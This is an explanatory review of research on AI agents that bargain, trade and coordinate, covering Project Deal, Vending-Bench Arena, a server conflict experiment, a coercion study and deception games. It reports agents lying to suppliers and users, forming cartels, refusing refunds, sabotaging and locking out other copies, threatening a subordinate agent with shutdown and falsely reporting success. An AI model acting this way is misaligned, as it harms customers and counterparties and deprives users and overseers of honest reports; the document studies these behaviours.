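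Anthropic assigned the models at random, and many people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, so it could compare how the two models did for the same person with the same belongings.

### What the stronger model gained

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.63 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
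| Price of 44 items that each model sold once | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Price received as seller, all 782 deals | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer, all 782 deals | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value for the effect on the chance of a sale is just above that, so Opus may well have sold more items, but the data aren't strong enough to establish it.

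In Anthropic's main example, the owner of a broken folding bike had an Opus agent in one market and a Haiku agent in another. Opus asked for $75. The buyer's agent pointed out that the tyres and latch needed work and offered $55, and they agreed on $65. Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. The $27 gap is about ten times the average effect, so the bike is an extreme case. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 with Opus and $35 with Haiku. Opus asked for $60 and let several interested buyers push the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and then came down. Much of the difference was already in the asking prices, which fits the evidence from simulated negotiations that opening prices matter a lot.

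Anthropic compares the price effects with the median price of $12, which puts the loss to Haiku's users at about a fifth of the price. The mean price of $20.05 is a fairer comparison for an average effect and puts the loss at about 13%. People took part in five or six deals per market, so at roughly $2.50 per deal, someone with Haiku would have lost around $14.

The two extra deals are harder to value. Employees listed about eight items each, so a 6.63-point increase in each item's chance of selling adds only about half a sale per person. Most of the extra deals were probably purchases, which benefit owners only if they want the items. In the real market, one man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

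The price estimates have a further weakness, which Anthropic acknowledges. People were assigned models at random, but the deals that took place weren't random. If Opus was better at finding sellers who were eager to get rid of their things, it would have paid less without being any better at bargaining. The count of deals per person avoids this problem because it includes everyone, whether or not they traded. For an owner, though, a lower price is worth the same whether it comes from better searching or better bargaining.

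Selection may also have inflated one of the published comparisons. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 when both agents ran on Opus. That $5.55 difference is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, presumably because the two sets of deals involved different goods.

Opus 4.5 is only about seven points ahead of Haiku 4.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but that gap was enough to affect prices. Agents on an open forum might meet much larger gaps. The experiment is weaker evidence of exploitation, which requires one agent to use another's limits. An agent that asks $40 for a ruby that others would buy for $65 has underpriced it before any opponent acts. Haiku may also have been more accommodating than Opus rather than less able, though the two models share a developer and probably differ less in disposition than rival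 companies' models do.

### Whether the owners noticed

Anthropic concluded that people with Haiku got worse deals but didn't seem to notice. The evidence comes from the survey, which showed employees their results from all four markets. Of the 69 employees, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it.

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06, both very close to the midpoint of 4. But on a two-sided scale, complaints in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose 1 means unfair to the seller and 7 means unfair to the buyer. A man whose Haiku agent sold his lamp too cheaply rates the deal 2, and a woman whose Haiku agent paid too much for a chair rates hers 6. Both noticed that they got a bad deal, but their ratings average 4. Haiku cost sellers and buyers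 about the same amount in Project Deal, so cancellation is a serious possibility. A better measure would record how far each rating was from 4 in the direction of unfairness to the person Haiku represented.

Employees also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales from best to worst. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. If owners had no preference, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time (p = 0.345). But 28 people are too few to show that owners were indifferent. The result would have been significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, and even if 70% of all such owners did, a sample of 28 would include that many only about half the time. Satisfaction with individual deals was 0.217 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, but this difference was also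 inconclusive (p = 0.378).

The rankings also depended on more than price. Someone might reasonably prefer the market in which Haiku found them a good armchair to the one in which Opus sold their mug for $3 more.

The survey therefore doesn't show whether the owners noticed. A better reason to expect people to miss such losses is that they rarely see what another agent would have achieved. An owner can tell that $38 was a poor price for the bike if the same bike also sold for $65. In an ordinary market the bike sells only once, and $38 for a broken bike looks reasonable. A loss of $2.50 is clear in an average over 782 deals, but hardly anyone could detect it in five or six, because prices vary much more than that for other reasons. The employees could compare four markets, so they had a better chance of noticing than most owners would.

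### Whether instructions can make up for a weaker model

Project Deal offers little evidence that owners who can't afford the best model can compensate by telling a cheaper one to bargain hard. Anthropic had Claude read the employees' interviews and pick out requests for aggressive tactics, such as "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Sellers who made these requests were not significantly more likely to sell an item (5.2 percentage points, p = 0.43). They got about $6 more for what they sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic allowed for that, the gain shrank to $0.95 (p = 0.275). Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than others, which could easily be chance (p = 0.778).

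The agents could follow instructions about style. One employee asked his agent to be an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it played the part, wiping away a tear while bargaining for the bike. However, people chose their own bargaining styles, whereas the models were assigned at random, so the null result on style is less secure than the findings about Opus and Haiku.

The economists Imas, Lee and Misra reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Agentic Interactions*. They asked people to write instructions for agents that would bargain over a used Toyota Camry. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so the agents had $4,000 of surplus to divide. Each person wrote one set of instructions for buying and another for selling, could test drafts as often as they liked, and earned a bonus that rose with the surplus their agents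 won. The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers to capture its wording. Differences in wording explained 63% of the variation in results, while the writers' measured characteristics, such as personality, explained about 17%. Changing the AI model made little difference.

People evidently differ in what *Agentic Interactions* (2026) calls machine fluency, the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it pursues one's goals. In *Agentic Interactions*, a summary of a talk by Imas, Bronevetsky (2026) contrasts bad instructions, which only set strict price limits, with good ones, which describe a strategy and the overall aim. Results were at least as unequal when agents bargained as when people bargained over the same car in person. The gender gap among people bargaining for themselves reversed when agents bargained for them.

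Anthropic notes the tension between these findings and its own, but the experiments differ in ways that could explain it. The car buyers and sellers wrote whole playbooks, whereas in Project Deal, Claude interviewed everybody and Anthropic turned the answers into prompts, which may have removed most of the difference between fluent and clumsy writers. Labelling instructions as aggressive or not also captures far less than their full wording. And if Imas and colleagues gave both sides of a negotiation a better model, much of the gain would have cancelled out.

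Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. It also had people rank ten books, and agents put 61% of pairs in the same order as their owners, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, and a more capable model might not learn much more from the same five minutes of conversation.

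### A market without cheats

The traders in Project Deal were volunteers from the company that made the agents, and every agent was a version of Claude. One trader asked his agent to make sure that people thought of him as "nice and not a haggler". The traders would meet in person to swap their goods, so an agent that sold a colleague a non-existent bike would have embarrassed its owner within days.

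Agents that face no such check can do a lot of harm. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated a second-hand market and told some of the agents to exploit other traders. They ran three markets of 100 agents each for 30 simulated days. They then made copies of each market, put one of five models in charge of the same 20 agents in each copy, and ran the copies for another week. With ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals these agents agreed to as sellers ended in a confirmed sale even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than listed. Instructions to exploit others raised that share to 33.4% and the agents' average weekly earnings from $20 to $33, mostly from selling things they had never owned.

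Aggressive instructions can therefore be very profitable if they extend to fraud and the platform treats a sale as complete once both agents confirm it. But even with ordinary instructions, all five models tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. Wang and colleagues found that, under instructions to exploit, GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of such sales, at 55.5%, above its newer successor, GPT-5.5.

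### Supervising an agent that may be losing

A bargaining agent seems to be what economists call a credence good, meaning that buyers can't judge its quality even after using it, as with many car repairs. If customers can't tell that their agent is losing them money, they have no reason to replace it, and its developer has less reason to improve it. In Project Deal, 46% of the volunteers said they would pay for such a service.

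Owners can help their agents by staying involved. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had eight models play seven bargaining games with and without a user to consult. Another AI model played the user. Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker model in Project Deal, gained 19.0%, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7%, which may have been due to chance. This suggests that involvement can partly make up for a weaker agent. Users who gave advice only at the start got about half the average benefit, and those who only sent messages like "I'll leave it to you" got none.

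But these users knew only what their own agents told them, and in 14.3% of games the agent misled its user. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Others reported counteroffers they had never sent, or invented deadlines to hurry the user into agreeing. Pan and colleagues found no correlation between this misconduct and the agents' payouts, so a user can't infer from a good price that the agent has been honest. Reading the whole negotiation would expose false reports, but it would remove much of the convenience of having an agent.

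### Unequal agents and unequal owners

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) divide the differences between people's agents into three kinds. Availability is whether someone has an agent. Quality covers the agent's intelligence, speed, reliability, access to tools and disposition. Quantity is how many agents a person or firm can run at once. These advantages compound, since a company with thousands of excellent agents can try far more approaches than a customer with one mediocre agent. Even identical agents can produce unequal results if some people are better at using them, as the car experiment suggests.

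In Project Deal, everyone had one agent and the same budget, so only the quality of the agents varied, and the people with Haiku still did worse. This matters for "universal basic agency", one of the remedies Sharp and colleagues discuss, which would entitle every citizen to a minimum level of AI assistance. The state could run a public agent or subsidise private ones. Either would make agents available to everyone, but people with a basic agent would still lose a little in each deal with people who have a better one. Backing a single provider could also leave citizens dependent on that company.

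A legal duty for agents to act only in their user's interest could deter developers from building agents that favour a platform or mislead their users. But it would do little for the owner of the bike, whose Haiku agent was, as far as anyone knows, already acting only in the owner's interest.

Other remedies depend on people knowing that they have lost. Common technical standards would let users switch to a better agent without losing access to the services they rely on, but users who think their agent is doing well won't switch. Nor will people use a right to sue if they don't know they have lost. Sharp and colleagues add that it is hard to assign responsibility under existing law when one agent simply outcompetes another. They also warn that limits on agents' power could hold back innovation, and that heavy regulation could lead developers to leave smaller countries, leaving people there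 with no agents at all.

Matching agents with others of similar ability would protect people who haven't noticed anything wrong. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) reports proposals to do this with credentials that certify what an agent can do, but expects no easy solution. Matching would also split the market. The person who most wants a folding bike may have a stronger agent than the bike's owner, and then the two could not trade.

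Testing seems more promising for dealing with unnoticed losses. Sharp and colleagues call for direct comparisons of how far stronger agents can out-negotiate weaker ones. A regulator or consumer group could do roughly what Anthropic did, by having different agents sell the same goods many times and publishing the results. These would show customers that an agent tends to lose 13% on each sale, which no single customer could work out from experience. Sharp and colleagues point out that societies already accept that some people have better lawyers than others. But someone who hires a cheap lawyer usually knows that better ones exist and roughly what they cost, and published tests would give the owners of cheap agents similar knowledge.

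Agents could also narrow existing gaps. Companies have long known more about prices than their customers, and Sharp and colleagues suggest that a consumer's agent could compare offers, negotiate and spot deceptive practices on a scale that no shopper could manage alone. Public agents could fill in forms and claim benefits for people who now miss out because the paperwork is too difficult. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users. A modest agent may be good enough for these tasks, and falling costs would let most people afford one. Someone who would otherwise have left the broken bike in the garage gains $38 by letting Haiku sell it, even if a neighbour with Opus would have got $65.

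## How stronger models treat others in simulated businesses and workplaces

A more capable agent can cost other people money just by bargaining well, as Claude Opus did in Project Deal. Whether it would also lie, break promises or threaten others depends on its disposition. Researchers can study this by giving a model a goal and the means to cheat, without telling it to cheat, and then reading its messages and, where they can, its reasoning.

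### Rival vending machines

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark from the San Francisco start-up Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It starts with $500, finds wholesalers online, haggles with them by email, sets prices and answers complaints. Some of the suppliers try to cheat it. Andon Labs tells the model in its prompt that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. A second version, *Vending-Bench Arena*, puts several models' machines at the same location. The models compete for customers and can email, trade with and pay one another, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

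In July 2026, Andon Labs ran six Arena games between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. The models knew their rivals were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which. They could report one another to "management", but according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), every report got the same automatic reply and management never intervened.

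According to Inc. Russia, Sol proposed the first price agreement. Each bottle cost the sellers $1.50, and Sol persuaded its rivals to agree that nobody would sell below $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, so it matched Sol's price the next day. Sol reported Opus to management and asked for it to be fined or disqualified, even though Sol had broken the agreement first.

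Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six games. Across those games it broke 11 agreements with rivals, while Sol broke two and Kimi one. These counts don't measure how reliable each model was, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break. Breaking a price-fixing agreement also hurts the rival that keeps its word but gives customers a lower price.

Opus 5 also started selling stock wholesale. It offered rivals a discount only if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them, and it threatened a price war if they refused. Opus 5 had this power because it held stock that others wanted, and a less capable model in the same position could have made the same offer.

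TechFeed reports final Arena balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Sol won while breaking far fewer agreements than Opus. Sol also paid customers $655 in refunds, while Opus paid $8.54. In one run, Opus reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and carried no clear penalty.

Opus 5 had done better than Sol when each ran a machine alone, averaging $11,182 to Sol's $9,619. Its average was a record at the time, which GPT-6 Astra has since raised to $15,515. TechRepublic mistakenly presents Opus 5's record as a result of competition.

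### When a rival is in trouble

In an earlier set of Arena games, Claude Opus 4.6 tried more directly to profit from a rival's weakness. It had already recruited Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 into a price agreement. When GPT-5.2 ran out of stock, Opus 4.6 sold it goods at markups of 22% to 75%, Claude World reports. Futurism adds that Opus 4.6 steered rivals towards expensive suppliers. Andon Labs' list of the model's misconduct, quoted in Inc., includes "taking advantage of a player in a desperate situation".

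The markups are not clearly exploitation. GPT-5.2 knew what it was paying and could refuse, and many human wholesalers would charge more to a shop with empty shelves. If GPT-5.2 ran out of stock because it had planned badly, Opus profited from GPT-5.2's limited ability, but only indirectly. Steering rivals to expensive suppliers is a clearer example of exploitation, because it works only on a rival that doesn't know about the cheaper ones.

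In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer, writing of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". It was the only model to start price agreements in five games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. This difference may be partly because Fable 5 talked to other agents more, sending about six times as many emails.

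Yet Fable 5 finished last in the Arena, despite its high score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Evidently a generally capable model that is inclined to dominate its rivals can still fail to do so.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found none of the deception seen in earlier Claude models, though Opus 4.8 still joined price agreements and threatened rivals that undercut them. It also earned much less than Opus 4.7, mainly because it trusted fraudulent wholesalers, accepted high prices and left its machine half empty. An honest agent could avoid all three mistakes, so the lower earnings are not good evidence that behaving well reduces profit.

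### Whether misconduct pays

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compares newer models with their predecessors, which makes it easier to separate ability from disposition. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This excludes honest mistakes, which are common because models often misremember prices.

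| Model | Average balance when playing alone | Conduct that Andon Labs observed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | invented supplier quotes, joined cartels in every Arena game |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
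| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | quoted real prices, never accepted a price agreement |

Of the two models with the cleanest records, one has the highest balance in the table and the other has the lowest. Each model had only five or six runs, so small differences in balance mean little, but there is no sign here that stronger models must cheat more or that cheating is the way to win.

Individual lies did save money. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for sodas but told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. This manipulation worked because the supplier couldn't check the claim. A cleverer supplier that couldn't check it either might also have believed it.

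The three newest models also played four Arena games against one another. GPT-6 Sol finished with an average of $10,530, Opus 5.5 with $8,094 and Grok 4.7 with $7,930. Sol earned 27% less than when it played alone, Grok 25% less and Opus 12% less. If Sol had made its money mainly by exploiting the others, competition should have hurt it least. Four games are too few to rule that out, but Sol seems to have won by running a better business.

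### Three copies on one server

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment on a conflict unrelated to profit. Three copies of one model worked on the same server for four hours. Each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model it tested.

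Every model soon assumed that the other copies were obstructing it on purpose. The copies sabotaged one another's work, disguised their own, and in many runs shut each other out of the server. Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended: one copy locked out the others (force), all but one gave up (passivity), all of them agreed on a settlement (truce), or they never settled.

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. A truce often began when one copy realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. The copies then apologised to one another in notes, removed their sabotage and asked a human to step in.

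The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended, so it understates how aggressively Mythos 5 acted. Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, often locked the other agents out before making peace. Anthropic concludes that skill at carrying out a task and skill at getting along with others vary separately, and that more capable models can take forceful action faster.

The experiment can't show how a capability gap affects behavior, because the copies were equally capable. Any of them could retaliate, which gave each a reason to settle. A model that could permanently shut out a much weaker one would have less reason to agree to a truce.

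The runs that ended peacefully also had problems. In several, the Mythos 5 copies agreed to hold a contest over which language performed best. The copy working in Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. It won, and the losers gave up their assigned tasks without authorisation. A less capable opponent would presumably be even less likely to notice a slanted test.

Equally capable agents can also cooperate at the expense of outsiders. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same goods with identical costs. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's public prices to the penny. Customers would have paid more as a result.

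### Models in charge of other models

A manager has power over a subordinate whether or not the manager is more intelligent. In 2026 the research group Compassion in Machine Learning tested how models use such power. The tested model needed another agent, Atlas, to do a simple office task, but Atlas politely refused every time. Nobody else could do the task, and according to the scenario, Atlas would be shut down if it failed. The tested model could write to Atlas again, report that the task was done, or report failure. It had no instructions to pressure Atlas.

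The researchers rated the pressure on a nine-step scale, from rephrasing the request to threatening Atlas's existence. When first cast as Atlas's peer, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro threatened its existence in 89 of 120 conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 generally went no further than rephrasing in the same role. They made one such threat in 60 conversations, during a later repeat of the test.

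In this version the models labelled the pressure in their own messages, so they could see that the scale included threats. When the researchers hid the scale, the four non-Anthropic models threatened Atlas's existence in 109 of 240 conversations (45%) as peers and 166 of 240 (69%) as managers. Authority raised the rate even though it gave the models no new way to get the work done. Gemini was the exception, as it already made threats in most conversations.

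Only Grok and Gemini lied about the result. Each claimed success in at least 20 of 30 conversations when they had no way to report failure. When they could report it, Grok never lied and Gemini lied once, but their threats did not change. Gemini also lied less, in 5 of 30 conversations, when failure no longer meant losing its place on the account. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek threatened Atlas but never lied about the result, so a model that is willing to coerce isn't necessarily willing to lie.

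The manager role also made the test more obvious. DeepSeek, the only model whose full reasoning the researchers could read, showed signs of suspecting a test in 10 of 30 conversations as a manager and 4 of 30 as a peer. It tended to make its most extreme threats when it was suspicious, so suspicion may have made such threats more likely.

These figures measure only the models' willingness to make threats, because Atlas never gave in and no threat could succeed. Some of the threats were also accurate warnings, since the scenario said that Atlas would be shut down. Atlas nearly always ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the two Claude models were usually dealing with another Claude model. The study doesn't show whether they would treat another company's model as gently.

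How a model treats others also depends heavily on the situation, so a good record on one test is weak evidence of how it will act when it has a rival. Sonnet 4.6 was mild with a subordinate that refused to work, but in most of Anthropic's server runs it fought until one copy had won or time ran out. According to TechFeed, Anthropic announced in July that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, the same week that Opus was breaking agreements in the Arena.

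### Crowding out

Smarter agents can also do worse as a group without mistreating each other. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents repeatedly decided whether to use a shared resource, such as a set of charging points. The resource had room for C agents and overloaded if more tried to use it. An agent won a point if it used the resource when there was room or stayed away when there wasn't, and otherwise lost a point.

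Each agent ran on a small, old language model that predicted demand from recent rounds. If the model put the probability of finding room at q, the agent tried to use the resource with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q),

where p is between 0 and 1. An agent with p = 1 follows its model's forecast, and an agent with p = 0 does the opposite. In the more sophisticated populations, agents ran on different models and adjusted p as they learned what worked. In the most elaborate one, they also formed "tribes" with similar values of p.

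Johnson compared these with a simple population in which each agent ignored the past and tried to use the resource with a fixed probability of C/7. The simple population caused the fewest overloads when there was room for fewer than about half the agents, but the sophisticated ones hardly ever overloaded the resource when there was more room. This is because sophisticated agents with similar habits act together, usually splitting into two tribes of three and a loner. A tribe of three overloads a resource with two places but fits easily into one with four.

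With only one place, the tribal population overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, compared with about 26% for the simple population according to the binomial formula. The followers in the tribal population still won points in 84.2% of rounds. Since there was room in only 8.5% of rounds, they must have won most of their points by correctly predicting the crowd and staying away. This took nothing from the other agents, although Johnson presents it as individuals profiting from collective failure.

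The comparison also favours the simple agents, because Johnson set their probability using the resource's capacity, which none of the agents knew. "Intelligence" here means variety, learning and tribes, so the main experiment doesn't test general ability. A follow-up that Johnson cites is more relevant. Mori and colleagues put GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same game and found that the larger models did worse.

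Anthropic saw a similar failure when agents had to share a system for running jobs and had no way to coordinate. The agents flooded it with requests, and in one run it accepted only 117 of 2.4 million. Anthropic attributes such failures to the agents' similarity, since copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same time. So matching agents by ability would not make a shared system safe, and could make crowding worse if the matched agents were also copies.

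### Whether the models are playing a part

How models play the cut-throat business game in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench may differ from how they would treat real customers, just as a person who bluffs at poker is not necessarily dishonest elsewhere. The models are told to make as much money as possible, and they often recognise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 considered skipping a refund because customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

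The instruction can't explain everything, because models with the same goal behaved very differently. Opus 5 joined cartels in every Arena game, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. But the two models may still differ only in how they think the game should be played, so a model's restraint isn't necessarily ethical. Opus 4.8 once turned down a price agreement because it was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thought it generally refused more out of fear of penalties than on ethical grounds.

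This objection applies less to the server experiment. Its models had an ordinary programming task and no instruction to beat anyone, and Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had already seen in real use. The conflict arose because the models carried out their instructions too single-mindedly.

Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, has two replies to the objection. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), he points out that ordinary business goals already reward misconduct, such as tax fraud, when it goes undetected. Real owners will tell their agents to make money, and few will list everything the agents mustn't do. He also argues, as Inc. Russia reports, that people can usually tell a game from real life but nobody has shown that current models can. An agent that cheats in a real sale because it thinks the sale is simulated still does real harm.

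A principal can do a good deal to restrain its own agent by giving it clear instructions. One version of the manager study included an instruction not to coerce Atlas, and TechRepublic reports that this reduced the worst escalation in all the models tested. A weaker agent that meets a stronger one in a market can rely on this less, because it can't see what the other agent's principal has told it to do.

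## How easily weaker models are misled

A weaker agent has to judge a stronger one mainly by its messages. Researchers can test how well models do this by keeping the deceptive model the same and changing only the model that receives its messages.

### Comparing reports to find a liar

Anthropic ran such a test in August 2026. In each run, a model made ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on reports from four scouts, which were simple scripts rather than AI models. Each scout covered part of the world, and the parts overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decisions. Nobody warned the model that a scout might be unreliable.

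Because the scouts' reports overlap, a listener can find the liar by comparing them. Suppose traffic moves at 60 km/h on the north road and 45 km/h on the south road. Scouts A and C correctly report 60 for the north road, and scouts A and B correctly report 45 for the south road. Scout D lies about both, reporting 15 for the north road and 60 for the south. If the listener trusts everyone and averages the reports, it gets (60 + 60 + 15)/3 = 45 for the north road and (45 + 45 + 60)/3 = 50 for the south, so it takes the slower road. Comparing the reports would show that, on each road, D contradicts two scouts who agree with each other.

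Finding the liar also helps with later decisions. Suppose A then reports 50 for a coast road and D reports 20, while B and C report 40 for an inland road. A listener with no record of D's earlier lies can't tell which coast report is false, so it averages them to 35 and goes inland. If it had kept one, it would have ignored D and taken the coast road, which is faster.

Anthropic scored each model against a policy of trusting every report and an ideal policy based on knowing which sources to ignore. For example, if trusting every report gave an accuracy of 0.60 and the ideal policy gave 0.90, a model that scored 0.75 would have recovered half the gap. Newer Claude models recovered more of the gap in all four scenarios. On routing decisions, where guessing between two routes would score 0.50, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85 as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to 0.62.

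Susceptibility to this kind of lie therefore fell from one generation of Claude models to the next. But the test measures the listener's susceptibility, not the effect of a capability gap, because the liar follows a script and its skill stays fixed. A capable liar would have told the truth about every road that two other scouts could see, and lied only about the rest. A listener that ignores how a speaker chooses its reports, like the credulous judge in the theory of persuasion, has little protection against this.

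Current models mislead one another in ways that comparing reports wouldn't reveal. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms held food, worth 2 points to an agent alone in a room, 1 point each to two that shared, and nothing to three or more. An agent in the fourth, the "death room", lost a point. One agent knew which room this was, and the others didn't know that anyone had been told. If each agent chose a different room, one of them would end up in the death room, so the informed agent could do well by letting another agent take it.

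Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of the runs in which it had the secret, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 82%. Grok 4.6 mostly stayed silent. Casey and colleagues classified only one of the 392 runs as mainly involving outright false statements, but they also count silence as deception. By that broad definition, the informed agent was deceptive in 73% of runs, with rates from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model of its family, to 100% for Opus 5, Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were not more honest.

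### When doubt is the mistake

A listener can also be too suspicious. Anthropic tested for this mistake with a "hidden profile" task, in which each member of a group holds part of the evidence. Suppose four agents are choosing between two houses. All four know the same three good points about house A, and each knows one good point about house B that the others don't. Each agent on its own would favour A by three points to one, but if they pooled what they know, they would favour B by four to three.

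Groups of four Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority of their votes in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups of other Claude models did so in 17% to 36% of runs. Four agents voting by coin toss would produce that majority 31% of the time, so even after discussion, most of these groups did little better than chance. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. The groups failed because members didn't share their facts, abandoned them too easily or ignored what others told them, but the vote doesn't show which.

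A listener that distrusts any claim made by only one member will catch the lying scout in one test but choose the wrong house in the other. It could do better by being more suspicious of claims that contradict other reports than of claims that add to them, since the scout contradicted what others had seen, while the house buyers added facts that nobody else had. However, a liar can exploit that rule by inventing a private fact. Mythos 5 readily acts on one member's unconfirmed information, which might make it easier to fool in this way, but neither of Anthropic's tests covers that case.

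Excessive doubt was harmful in the room game. In 79 runs the informed agent was honest, and its warnings reached 237 listeners. Of the listeners that voiced doubts, 44% then entered the death room, compared with 21% of the rest. Some of the most capable models were among the most suspicious. Opus 5 voiced doubts 84% of the time and Fable 5 76%. The doubts may not have caused all of the difference, because the game ran in real time and an agent that argued had less time to choose a room.

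The listeners' doubts were reasonable, because they had no reason to think that anyone could identify the death room. A warning therefore looked like a trick to keep a food room free. When Casey and colleagues told every agent that one of them knew which room it was, at least one listener entered the death room in only 0.4% of the honest runs, down from 88%. Deception also fell sharply in six of the eight models. But false statements became the main behaviour in 42 runs, and nearly all of them were denials by an informed agent that others had questioned.

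Listeners also seem to judge a warning partly by how it is written. Casey and colleagues made two honest versions of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, one by adjusting its internal activity while it ran and the other by giving it extra training. Both typically gave three warnings per run. The adjusted version wrote longer warnings, which only 4% of listeners questioned, and nobody entered the death room. The retrained version wrote one-line warnings, which 37% of listeners questioned, and at least one listener entered the death room in 22% of runs. Dishonest models can also write long warnings, so length does not show that a warning is honest.

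### When the stronger model does the misleading

Measuring the effect of a capability gap requires varying the ability of both the speaker and the listener. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this. Three agents answered a maths problem, read one another's full answers and revised their own, for up to four rounds. Two agents ran on the same model, and the third, the outsider, ran on a different one. In some groups, the researchers told the outsider to defend a plausible wrong answer. They measured the capability gap by comparing how accurately each model answered the same problems in a group where all the agents ran on that model.

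The results after one exchange, in percentage points compared with a group of three identical listeners, were:

| | Weaker outsider (3 pairings) | Stronger outsider (6 pairings) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest outsider: listeners' accuracy | +0.5 | +9.6 |
| Lying outsider: right answers that listeners gave up | +0.4 | +10.2 |
| Lying outsider: listeners' accuracy | +0.5 | −4.8 |

A lying model weaker than its listeners did almost no damage in the first exchange, while a stronger one led them to abandon about a tenth more of their right answers. This evidence is thin, because the weaker-liar group had only three pairings and the statistical test could not have given a p-value below 0.25, however large the effect. The fall in accuracy with a stronger liar could also be chance (p = 0.094).

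Nilayam and colleagues then kept the small model Qwen-7B as the listener and changed only the outsider. Qwen gave up 2.6% of its right answers when Gemma-3-12B argued against them and 6.0% when the much stronger GPT-OSS-120B did. Part of the difference may be that GPT-OSS followed the instruction to lie almost every time, while Gemma followed it only 69% of the time. After four rounds, Qwen's accuracy had risen by 21 points with an honest GPT-OSS and fallen by 6 with a lying one.

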